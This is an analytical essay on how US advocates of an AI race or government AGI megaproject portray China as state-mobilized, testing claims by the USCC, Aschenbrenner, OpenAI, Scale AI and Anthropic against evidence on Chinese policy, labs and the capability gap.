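# Portrayals of a state-mobilized China in American arguments for an AI race or megaproject

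## The American proposals and China's AI sector in outline

Since about 2017, American executives, officials and commentators have argued that the United States is in a race with China over artificial intelligence and must speed up to win. Many base this argument on the claim that China's government has mobilized the country's economy, or soon will, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything.

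In its simplest form, the argument is that China is mobilizing to build AGI, that whoever builds it first gains lasting power over everyone else, and that the United States must therefore get there first. Strategists call this power a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. Some advocates want a megaproject, a single large programme that the government funds and directs. They often call it a "Manhattan Project" for AI, after the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, and a commission that advises Congress on China recommended one in November 2024. Others want private companies to run the race while the government helps with permits, contracts and lighter rules. Without the claim about China, there might still be reasons to want AGI early, but most of the urgency would disappear.

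*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history published by Transformer in spring 2026, dates American alarm about Chinese AI to 2017. That July China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The same year, Sam Altman of the AI company OpenAI warned American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators that restrictions on American firms would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. In 2021 a national commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked for a five-fold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted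 in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model. The next day Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July, opened by describing a race for global dominance. By September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, was arguing for a slower pace, but in a passage that opens Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he said democracies could slow down only by as much as they lead the Party.

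Several of these people stood to gain from being believed. One official later dismissed Altman's claim as a sales pitch, and Aschenbrenner went on to start a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025), a literature review, traces the framing largely to governments and pundits who treat AI as a security matter. It also reports critics' charge that the framing exaggerates China's abilities and serves technology firms and defence contractors. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also paid for some of the think-tank work that shaped Biden's policy. These interests and criticisms do not settle whether the claim about China is true.

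### What "state-mobilized" asserts

The portrayal of China as state-mobilized combines the claims that its leaders want AGI in particular, that the state directs the labs, and that the state provides funding on a large scale. Any one of these can be true without the others. Beijing could want AGI and leave the work to private firms, or it could spend heavily on AI for factories and hospitals and have no interest in AGI. A lab's founder can also want something that his government does not. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate that the newsletter staged in early 2025 between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", the Believer quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, as saying "Our destination is AGI." The Skeptic answers that Liang complained of Chinese investors who want quick returns, and that the government's annual work report used familiar language about applications even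 after he met the premier, Li Qiang, to discuss it.

ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, above all on government policy. The test was demanding because passing it required believing that AI will probably surpass people in essentially all relevant cognitive domains within years, and that this justifies matching investment. A leadership with only a patient, long-run interest in AGI would fail it.

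Portrayals of China as "mobilized" also mix claims about the present with forecasts. In 2017 Altman claimed that a Chinese AGI project already existed, while Aschenbrenner forecast that the Party would start one. An existing project of that size ought to leave traces. ChinaTalk looked for radical pooling of resources by government or big investors and a change of tone in public statements, and in early 2025 it found neither. The Skeptic pointed out that China had added an estimated million or more AI chips in 2024, but in small, scattered and often underused clusters. This evidence does not undermine the claim that China *could* mobilize, which rests on what the Chinese state has done before and the powers it holds. No present-day budget or data centre could count decisively against that claim.

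### The whole-of-nation system and the 2017 plan

The belief that China could mobilize quickly draws on a Chinese idea, *juguo tizhi*, or the whole-of-nation system, which means concentrating the country's resources on a chosen goal. Fan and Lu, who study Chinese athletics, use the phrase for the elite sports system that made China an Olympic power within a couple of decades and measured success in medals. Chinese writers also use it for the Mao-era weapons programmes. Jiang's *Practice, characteristics, and implications of national science and technology system* (2025) describes how industrial ministries, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, universities, defence institutes and local bodies worked as five "armies" on nuclear weapons and a nuclear submarine. Jiang works at a plant in the nuclear industry and recommends the method for advanced weapons today, so the account is a favourable one.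 The economist Keyu Jin (2022) wrote that China had carried the approach over from sport to technology, with an intensity unseen since Mao's decision to build the bomb, and blamed American limits on Chinese firms' access to technology for provoking this.

Xi Jinping's version, the "new-type" whole-of-nation system, dates from about 2019. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi’s ‘New National System’ Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment*, the Party leadership picks the missions, including AI and chips. Ministries turn these into programmes, and state-owned enterprises, national laboratories, universities and companies such as Huawei carry them out. Private firms, local governments and venture capital join in as "social resources". The system is new in its use of markets, with firms helping to set the strategy as well as carrying it out. Beijing credits the system with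 its lunar landings, the Beidou navigation satellites and the C919 airliner. Much of this account comes from the Party's own publications and describes how the Party wants the system to work. In each of these successes, the state also set a single target and largely owned the enterprise that had to meet it, which is not the case for AI models. In early 2025, ChinaTalk saw no sign that Xi had turned his talk of bomb-style mobilization into a concerted push for AGI.

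The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 combines state mobilization with a leading role for the market. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to keep level with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Each date also has an industrial target, which for 2030 is a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) and related industries worth ten times that. The objectives name brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence, but not AGI. One of the plan's principles is to use the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings", which is the whole-of-nation idea. The next, "Market-Dominant", leaves the choice of technical direction to companies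 and makes government responsible for planning, support and regulation.

In DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, the translators warned readers at the time neither to take the plan too literally nor to ignore it. They called it vague and grandly ambitious, as such documents usually are, but also a source of "real signals and measures worthy of attention". Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, pointed out that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the plan, while the bureaucracy was only "lurching into motion". The state's "AI megaproject" of that period spent about $300 million, by the ChinaTalk Skeptic's figure, on dozens of small research projects. The 2030 goal still stands. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes it as a $100 billion industry that adds more than $1 trillion of value elsewhere in the economy, and finds that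 Beijing discusses AI less abstractly than Washington does and with more concern for industrial uses.

### The Chinese developers

Three kinds of organization train China's best-known models.

- The large platforms are Alibaba (online retail and cloud computing, with the Qwen models), ByteDance (the owner of TikTok, with the Doubao chatbot), Tencent (the owner of WeChat, with Hunyuan) and Baidu (search, with ERNIE). They can pay for AI out of other businesses. In early 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, over three years for cloud and AI hardware.
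- The start-ups are DeepSeek, which lives on money from its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer; Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, which took $1 billion from Alibaba; MiniMax, whose chief executive has compared the road to AGI to the Long March; and Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in 2019. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by July, as CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noted, investors valued it at $65 billion on 2025 revenue of $105 million.
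- The state-backed institutes include the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhejiang Lab, Pengcheng Lab and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The last of these has AGI in its name, but its director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that enlarging language models will lead there and thinks a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

Huawei matters to all of them as the main domestic designer of AI chips. RAND found that private firms drive most of the sector's growth and that state support makes them more competitive. An official slogan describes the arrangement: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." In *China's Approach to AI*, Yu (2026) describes the stage as electricity, data centres, chips and trained people, which central and local governments plan and subsidize, and on which companies then compete. The division between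 government and companies is not strict, since state-led funds bought into Zhipu in March 2025 and the government licenses chatbots before the public may use them.

### The size of the capability gap

Claims that Chinese models are some number of months behind usually refer to the backward-looking gap, which the commentator scaling01 defines in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* as the time since the leaders reached the laggard's current performance. The time the laggard will need to match today's leader must be forecast and may be longer or shorter. Estimates of the gap also jump because companies release models only every few weeks or months.

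The measures also differ. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index, while CAISI runs its own suite of benchmarks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured only hacking ability, using 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks to attack. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also measured only hacking ability, using Epoch's cyber index. Some of these evaluations compare countries, while others compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify, with closed models that companies keep private. Because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, people often substitute one comparison for the other, though the two are only roughly equivalent.

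| Source and date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, general index | 7 months on average since 2023 (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, broad suite | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
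| Barry, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 against closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

How far DeepSeek's V4 Pro trails the leading models depends on the test. CAISI put it eight months behind overall. On AISI's short hacking tasks it was five months behind, but on the long simulated attacks it did worse than a second-tier American model that was already seven months old. AISI cautions against treating its results as a measure of other abilities.

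The gap between American and Chinese models looks much smaller in percentage scores. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index described it as "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March and the lead having changed hands several times since early 2025. On Epoch's index, by contrast, every model at the frontier since 2023 is American. Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3 per cent difference in October on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, where a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 against Anthropic's 83.4. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) adds that only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. When strong models score close together on a test, two points may represent many months of progress. Other scales show wider gaps. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index of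 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, shortly after a change of method had somewhat lowered Chinese models' relative standing.

Those two scores come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article also suggests that the gap could grow to nine months because of tighter American rules on renting chips in Asia and new defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. The nine-month figure is a projection, and the article treats Barry's hacking result as if it covered intelligence in general. The broad comparisons that measure the gap in months deserve the most weight, and they put the leading Chinese models some seven or eight months behind.

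Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and none had a clear answer.

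## The case for an American government project to build AGI

One response to the fear of losing the lead is for the American government to fund AGI itself. The idea reached Congress through the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to advise it on how economic ties with China affect national security. The Commission cannot spend money or make rules. In November 2024, all 12 members voted for the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which contained 32 recommendations. Funding AGI was first among the ten that the commissioners considered most important, ahead of ending the duty exemption for parcels worth less than $800.

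### What the Commission asked for

The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) urges Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defines AGI as systems that are as good as or better than people across all cognitive domains and that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system as good as a competent person in every field would meet the first half of this definition, but only something close to superintelligence would meet the second, so a contract written to it would leave officials unsure when the project had finished. The drafting also seems to have been hasty, since the newsletter Hyperdimensional and The Washington Times (2024) both quoted the definition that week with "usurp" where the official text now has "surpass".

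One of the two tools the commissioners asked for is "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress normally funds agencies a year at a time, so a company that builds a data centre for the government risks being dropped from the next year's budget. A multiyear contract shifts much of that risk to the government and lets the company borrow against the promised income.

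The other tool is a "DX rating" under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules that let the Pentagon put its orders ahead of a supplier's other work. DX is the higher of the system's two ratings, and the Pentagon reserves it for a few of the most urgent programmes. A supplier that cannot fill every order on time must fill DX orders first, even ahead of military orders with the lower rating. The commissioners wanted the rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", which could cover chips, transformers and cooling equipment.

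The recommendation does not specify a budget, lead agency or completion date. It also leaves open whether the government would own the finished system and how to keep it under control. Read literally, the recommendation is for a very large purchasing programme with priority access to supplies, in which private companies would build the system.

### What the Commission knew about Chinese AI

The USCC's evidence on China, in the supporting chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), is mixed. The commissioners found the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and credited China with "mixed success" in AI overall. They quoted analysts who found that many Chinese AI companies struggled to get investment and computing power. They also cited research by Ngor Luong and two colleagues at a Georgetown University think tank, concluding that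 most of the state-seeded funds that steer capital to favoured industries fall short of their ambitions.

Other parts of the chapter support the picture of a mobilizing state. The commissioners recalled Project 596, the national programme that gave China the atomic bomb in 1964, and argued that Xi had tightened the Party's control over research. They also wrote that China was pursuing "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts to develop advanced AI models". The word "ostensibly" implies that private labs serve the state, but the commissioners did not explain in the findings why they thought so. The key findings on AI also do not mention any Chinese programme to build AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence for a race "threadbare" in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*.

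The commissioners who defended the recommendation argued instead from the advantage of being first. Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. He said the government would work through contracts with AI companies, with the details left to the executive branch. Jacob Helberg told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon, so his employer stood to gain from such a programme.

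This argument does not depend on China having mobilized. If the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, even a modest chance that China gets there first could justify a large programme, much as a small chance of fire justifies insurance. Being first would matter much less if rivals could copy the technology within a year, and neither Kuiken nor Helberg explained why AGI would be harder to copy than today's AI models, which Chinese developers match after some months.

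The Commission has since given AGI less prominence. The first recommendation in the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is to create a single agency for economic statecraft, which would merge the offices that enforce export controls and sanctions. This proposal also led that year's list of ten priorities, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

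In March 2026 Luong, by then an analyst on the Commission's staff, compared the 2024 definition of AGI with the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, or "general AI". *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) explains that the term in Chinese documents means broadly capable systems, which policy ties to aims such as factory productivity. Luong describes a Chinese theory that a country can lead through wide adoption and constant improvement, without a single breakthrough model. She leaves open whether Beijing prefers this approach or was forced into it by a shortage of chips. If she is right, the Commission in 2024 wanted to race China to a goal that Chinese policy was not pursuing. But her paper is staff research, and the commissioners have not adopted its view. The Chinese term is also the ordinary translation of AGI, so its use alone does not show what a particular official or founder means.

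### Aschenbrenner's chain of premises

The Commission offered little argument for why AGI in particular calls for a national project. Aschenbrenner (2024) had made that argument five months earlier in "Situational Awareness". He expected AGI by about 2027, and superintelligence soon afterwards because AI systems would take over AI research. He did not number his premises, but his argument about China runs as follows.

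1. Superintelligence is militarily and economically decisive. His model is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with weapons a generation ahead destroyed a large Iraqi army in a ground campaign of about 100 hours. Automated research could open a similar gap very quickly, so a lead of a year or even some months might be enough. This premise concerns the technology and applies to any rival.
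2. China is able to compete. In his chapter summaries he wrote that "China isn't at all out of the game yet". China can make usable though inferior AI chips, and it adds electricity supply much faster than the United States does, which matters because power limits the size of data centres. It can steal the research it lacks. This premise is about what China *could* do.
3. The Party will wake up. As AI products earn more and the approach of AGI becomes plain, Beijing will make an extraordinary effort to win. This is a forecast, and Aschenbrenner did not claim that the effort existed in 2024.
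4. Private labs cannot keep secrets from a determined state. He predicted that within 12 to 24 months the labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Party, in a passage that Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes. This premise does describe the present, but it concerns weak American security and Chinese spying, which a state can do without mobilizing its economy.
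5. The American state must therefore take over. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the main researchers at a secure site and a vast computing cluster under national protection.

The absence of a Chinese megaproject counts against Altman's 2017 claim, but it does not refute this argument, because none of the argument's steps requires China to be mobilized now.

The second premise is the easiest to check, and the Commission's own chapter casts doubt on half of it. In 2024 the commissioners judged that China was unlikely to catch up at scale in high-end AI chips with its current technology. Chinese factories could make advanced chips with older equipment, but too many were flawed, and China made only about 1 per cent of the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. The commissioners added that military uses would probably need only a fraction of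 the chips that commercial AI does, which leaves some room for Aschenbrenner's worry. The difference in computing power was still large in 2025. By Luong's figures, xAI used about 33 times as much to train Grok 4, the largest American model that year, as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, the largest Chinese one. China's abundant electricity is of little use without the chips to use it. Yet Chinese models trail American ones by only months, which suggests that efficient methods, or copying, can make up for part of the missing hardware.

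Theft is therefore central to the case. Advocates can point to cases such as that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom the Justice Department charged in March 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with companies in China. The AI security consultants Jeremie and Edouard Harris went further than Aschenbrenner. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), written after a year's work on how to secure such a programme, they stated that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the American frontier labs. This is a judgement about probability that goes beyond what the publicly known cases show.

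Aschenbrenner's deadline passed in mid-2026, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether he was right. The leading Chinese models were still about seven or eight months behind, but that does not rule out theft, because a lab that stole a method might lack the chips to use it at full scale. He also had a personal connection to the subject, since OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 and he has said that a major reason was a memo he wrote to its board about poor security. The company denies this.

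Even if the labs do leak, Congress could order them to meet military security standards without taking them over. Aschenbrenner replied that only a government has the vetting, the counter-intelligence service and the legal powers to hold off another state's spies. His other reason does not depend on China. He thought it wrong for a start-up to command a weapon of this importance, and trusted the American constitution to restrain a government that did.

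The conclusion fits poorly with Aschenbrenner's general politics. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes his statement that he would "almost never advocate for heavy government involvement in technology or industry", and describes his plan as the largest peacetime nationalization of industry in American history. Aschenbrenner had in mind something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with an aircraft maker such as Lockheed Martin, where the company stays private but the state decides what it builds and who may have it.

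### A scenario in which China centralizes

Aschenbrenner forecast that the Party would wake up to AGI but said little about what it would do next. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes the Party's response month by month. It mainly follows two invented companies, the American "OpenBrain" and the Chinese "DeepCent", which stands in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others.

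In the scenario, China's leader has long preferred factories to software and has given AI companies little help. By mid-2026 he accepts that China is falling behind because it has too little computing power, and he starts to nationalize AI research. The companies must share their findings, and over the following year the best researchers join a single group under DeepCent. New chips, whether made in China or smuggled from Taiwan, go to one enormous data centre, the Centralized Development Zone, beside a nuclear power station. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model.

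After this, the zone holds about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, roughly as much as one leading American lab. Kokotajlo and his colleagues imagine China centralizing because it is losing, and still not catching up. Even with the stolen model, DeepCent stays about two months behind OpenBrain and has much less computing power. They also imagine the United States centralizing in response. In one of the scenario's two endings, the president uses emergency powers to give OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors.

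The scenario is so detailed that people can easily mistake it for a report on Chinese plans, but it gives no evidence that Beijing intends to centralize anything. It is presented as a best guess based on trends, war games and expert comment, with a warning that uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. It aims to be accurate, not to recommend the events it describes. Readers can check its prediction of a forced merger in 2026, and so far the visible signs point the other way. Zhipu listed on the stock market in January 2026, and Luong records that MiniMax also went public in Hong Kong, raising $619 million. It would be odd to sell outside shareholders stakes in companies that Beijing was about to merge into one national laboratory.

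### What the Manhattan Project comparison carries over

The Manhattan Project, which both Aschenbrenner and the Commission took as a model, began in 1942 under the US Army. It cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. The government owned the main plants, and companies such as DuPont built and ran them under contract. Supporters of an AI version want to copy its secrecy, its single powerful customer and its deadline.

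The Manhattan Project's single customer is the feature that carries over least well to AI. In 1942 nobody but the government wanted an atomic bomb or could have paid for one, so public money created an industry that would not otherwise have existed. AI companies already sell their products to hundreds of millions of people. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than ten times the cost of the bomb project after inflation. A government programme on the wartime scale would add little to that spending, but it could still provide priority access to scarce equipment. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, obtained the right to use the highest wartime priority rating in September 1942, and the DX rating is its modern equivalent.

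Aschenbrenner cares most about secrecy, but state control of the Manhattan Project made spying harder without preventing it. Groves isolated his scientists at Los Alamos, in the New Mexico desert, and had them vetted and watched. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked there, still passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. AI would be harder to guard, because the trained model is a file that a thief can copy and the people who know the methods move between companies. The site would also be hard to hide, and rivals who saw it being built might try to sabotage it.

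The 1942 deadline came from the fear that Germany would build the bomb first, though work continued after American investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near one. The scientists also knew what they had to produce, and a single explosion in July 1945 showed that they had succeeded. AGI has no agreed test, as the Commission's two-part definition shows, and the commissioners set no date. Without a clear endpoint, a race can continue as long as its backers want money for it.

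Kuiken's other comparison, with the Apollo programme, avoids some of these problems. Apollo had a public goal that anyone could check, a deadline and large contracts for private companies, and NASA ran it openly. But landing on the Moon first gave the United States prestige without the power to stop the Soviet Union from going there too, and the AGI argument gets its force from the prospect of that kind of power.

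### The Genesis Mission

President Trump made the same comparison in an executive order of 24 November 2025, which launched the Genesis Mission as an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He described the country as being in a race for global technology dominance in AI and gave the work to the Department of Energy, which inherited the project's wartime laboratories.

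The order commits the department to a platform that joins the national laboratories' supercomputers to the government's scientific data. Researchers are to use it to train AI models for science and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. Trump gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific and technical challenges in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and quantum science. Within 270 days the secretary was to try to show the platform working on at least one of them.

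This is a different kind of project from the one the Commission proposed. The order does not mention AGI, and its goal is to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Trump did not grant the multiyear contracting authority or the DX rating that the commissioners wanted, and he made the work subject to congressional appropriations. AI companies contribute models and computing power as partners and remain free to build and sell their own systems. The order resembles the wartime project in its short deadlines, its use of the same laboratories, and its rules on security and the vetting of users. It describes a race but does not name China or any other opponent.

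A later administration could build an AGI programme on the platform, since secure computers and a working relationship with the companies would already be in place. Congress, to which the Commission addressed its 2024 recommendation, would still have to provide the money and the purchasing powers.

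## The case for winning through private companies

Most American advocates of an AI race want companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rather than a government project, to develop the most capable AI first. They want Washington to help these companies and keep the best chips away from China. The Trump administration took this position in July 2025, and the heads of several leading labs hold versions of it.

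This position relies less on a Chinese megaproject than Aschenbrenner's case did. American companies are already building advanced AI, so its advocates only have to show that slowing them down would be dangerous. The advocates describe China in different ways, each supporting a different request to Washington.

### China as a spender and a commander

Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI pays hundreds of thousands of contractors to label and produce training data for AI companies, portrayed China mainly as a government that spends more on AI than the American government does. His January 2025 advertisement directed readers to a letter Scale AI had published online. In it he told Trump that the United States was in "a new kind of technological arms race", that Chinese models were no longer a year behind, and that China's government "outspends our government by about 10 times on AI implementation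 and adoption".

That ratio is the letter's most specific claim about the Chinese state, but Wang gave neither a source for it nor the underlying figures. It leaves out private money, which pays for most American AI. It also concerns putting AI to use, and the letter does not mention AGI. A government could fit the description by buying a lot of software for hospitals and police forces, even if it had no plan to build AGI.

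Wang wrote that Washington put about 90 per cent of its AI money into algorithms, while leading technology companies spent roughly 60 per cent on computing power, 30 per cent on data and 10 per cent on algorithms. His first request was for public spending to look more like theirs and to exceed China's. Scale AI sells data, so it would benefit from such a shift. Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, called it a huge mistake to dismiss such proposals as self-interested hype. Wang's interest does not make his ratio wrong, but he gave no source for it, so it rests on his word alone. Albergotti also asked him about safety. "Safety is not the number one goal", Wang answered. "Leadership is the number one goal."

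OpenAI added the claim that the Chinese state commands the country's AI labs. In a March 2025 submission for the White House's AI Action Plan, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, wrote that America's AI sector was approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The date matches the State Council's 2017 AI plan, whose objectives do not include AGI, but a reader of Lehane's sentence could easily conclude that Beijing had set a deadline for AGI.

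Lehane described DeepSeek as "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He gave no figure for the subsidy, and DeepSeek's known funding comes from its parent, High-Flyer. On control, he pointed out that Chinese law requires the company to hand over user data on demand, and that the Party could compel it to alter its models in harmful ways. Those are good reasons to keep DeepSeek's models out of a power station, but they are evidence that the Party could compel DeepSeek, which it would not need to do if it already ran the company.

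He was similarly inconsistent about mobilization. In one passage he lists China's "ability to quickly marshal resources" as a strategic advantage, meaning data, energy, technical talent and money for chips. In a later passage he warns of competition with China "and its commandeered resources", as though China had already mobilized them.

### What the companies asked for and what they got

Lehane listed four Chinese advantages, two of which come from American laws. He counted 781 AI bills already introduced in state legislatures that year, and argued that Chinese companies could ignore the resulting laws more easily than American ones could. He therefore asked the federal government to shield companies from state rules on the safety of the most advanced models, in return for their voluntary cooperation with federal testers.

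Lehane also complained about copyright, writing that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can train on any text they like and American companies cannot. This argument requires only that Chinese companies ignore foreign copyright, which they could do without help from the state, but Lehane presented their free access to data as a consequence of "concerted state support for critical industries". Trump used a simpler version of the argument when he launched the Action Plan in July. Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues, in *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*, quote him as saying that AI companies could not pay for every article and book, and that "China's not doing it". The plan does not deal with copyright directly.

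OpenAI also wanted government help with construction, including tax credits, loans, purchase guarantees for computing power, and a law to expand power lines, fibre and gas pipelines on the scale of the 1956 interstate highway programme. Lehane proposed "rated orders" under the Defense Production Act, so that data centres could get gas turbines and transformers ahead of other customers. The DX rating that the USCC wanted for its AGI programme is part of the same priority system. In both proposals, private companies build the AI and the state gives them priority for equipment. The main difference is that under a megaproject the government also decides what to build.

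The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gave the companies much of what they had asked for on construction and regulation. It recommends exempting many data-centre projects from full environmental review, opening federal land to them, and steering federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" rules. Under the plan, the federal government's job is to "create the conditions where private-sector-led innovation can flourish".

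The plan defines victory as having the largest AI ecosystem, because whoever has it "will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. By that measure, a country could win without being first to AGI. The White House saw slow adoption by large organizations as a bigger obstacle to AI's full benefits than a lack of better models. It wanted American chips, models and software to become the standard in allied countries, and American developers to lead in open-weight models too.

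The introduction to *America's AI Action Plan* refers to "our competitors" without naming China, but readers took the phrase to mean China. On the day the plan was published, for example, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) described a policy for supremacy "in the race with China". Later chapters name China in recommendations that officials test Chinese models for Party talking points and resist Chinese influence in international standards bodies. The government's online summary of the plan also contrasts American energy capacity, which it describes as stagnant since the 1970s, with China's fast-growing electricity grid. That contrast supports faster permits for power lines regardless of what Beijing intends to do with its electricity.

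The plan also recommends that the intelligence agencies prioritise collecting information on foreign frontier AI projects. It does not specify whether the purpose is to watch a known programme or to find out whether one exists.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei's case starts from China's political system. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The members would secure their chip supply, expand quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. They would use the resulting military superiority as a threat, while offering a share of AI's benefits to a growing group of countries in exchange for supporting the coalition.

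*Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes passages in which Amodei gave his reasons. American policymakers had once expected trade to make China more liberal, he argued, but it had not, and "we now seem headed for a second cold war with a resurgent authoritarian bloc". He also thought that AI would not inherently favour democracy, so democracies would have to make sure that they led.

Amodei's argument holds even if China has not mobilized. It requires only that AI will give its leader great power, that an autocratic government would use that power worse than a democratic one, and that China has some realistic chance of taking the lead. In early 2025, just after DeepSeek's success, he told ChinaTalk that the United States had three to five companies that could make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had now joined them. One is enough for his argument, because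 the Party could use whatever that company built.

By January 2026 he thought the chance was larger. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote in a new essay that China was second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it, and that its government "operates a high-tech surveillance state". He also named AI companies, including his own, as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

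The coalition would act against autocracies as well as defend itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* quotes Amodei as wanting to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", although he ruled out mass surveillance and propaganda by democracies at home. Reading that might make a Chinese leader with no interest in AGI start to pursue it, so the strategy could help create the rival effort it is meant to beat.

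### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic set out the position most fully in its May 2026 paper *2028*, which describes two possible futures. In one, the democracies hold a commanding lead, and in the other, China is almost level. Anthropic expects that by 2028 there will be "transformative" AI, which it likens to a "country of geniuses in a data center". It argues that the political systems where the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules for everyone. Past dictatorships needed large numbers of people to watch and punish the rest, and AI could do that work without them.

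In the paper, Anthropic describes China's labs as "under the jurisdiction and control of the Chinese Communist Party". The Party clearly has jurisdiction, since it can give orders to any company on its territory, but control is a larger claim. To support it, Anthropic points out that the Chinese army buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and predicts that the Party would have first access to any dangerous new model a Chinese lab produced. But buying from a company is different from running it, and Anthropic itself had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The prediction may well be right, but it concerns what the Party would do with a finished model and does not show that the Party sets the labs' research goals. Elsewhere in the paper, Anthropic places Chinese firms only under the Party's "jurisdiction", and then calls the whole Chinese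 sector "CCP-controlled" in the heading of its second scenario.

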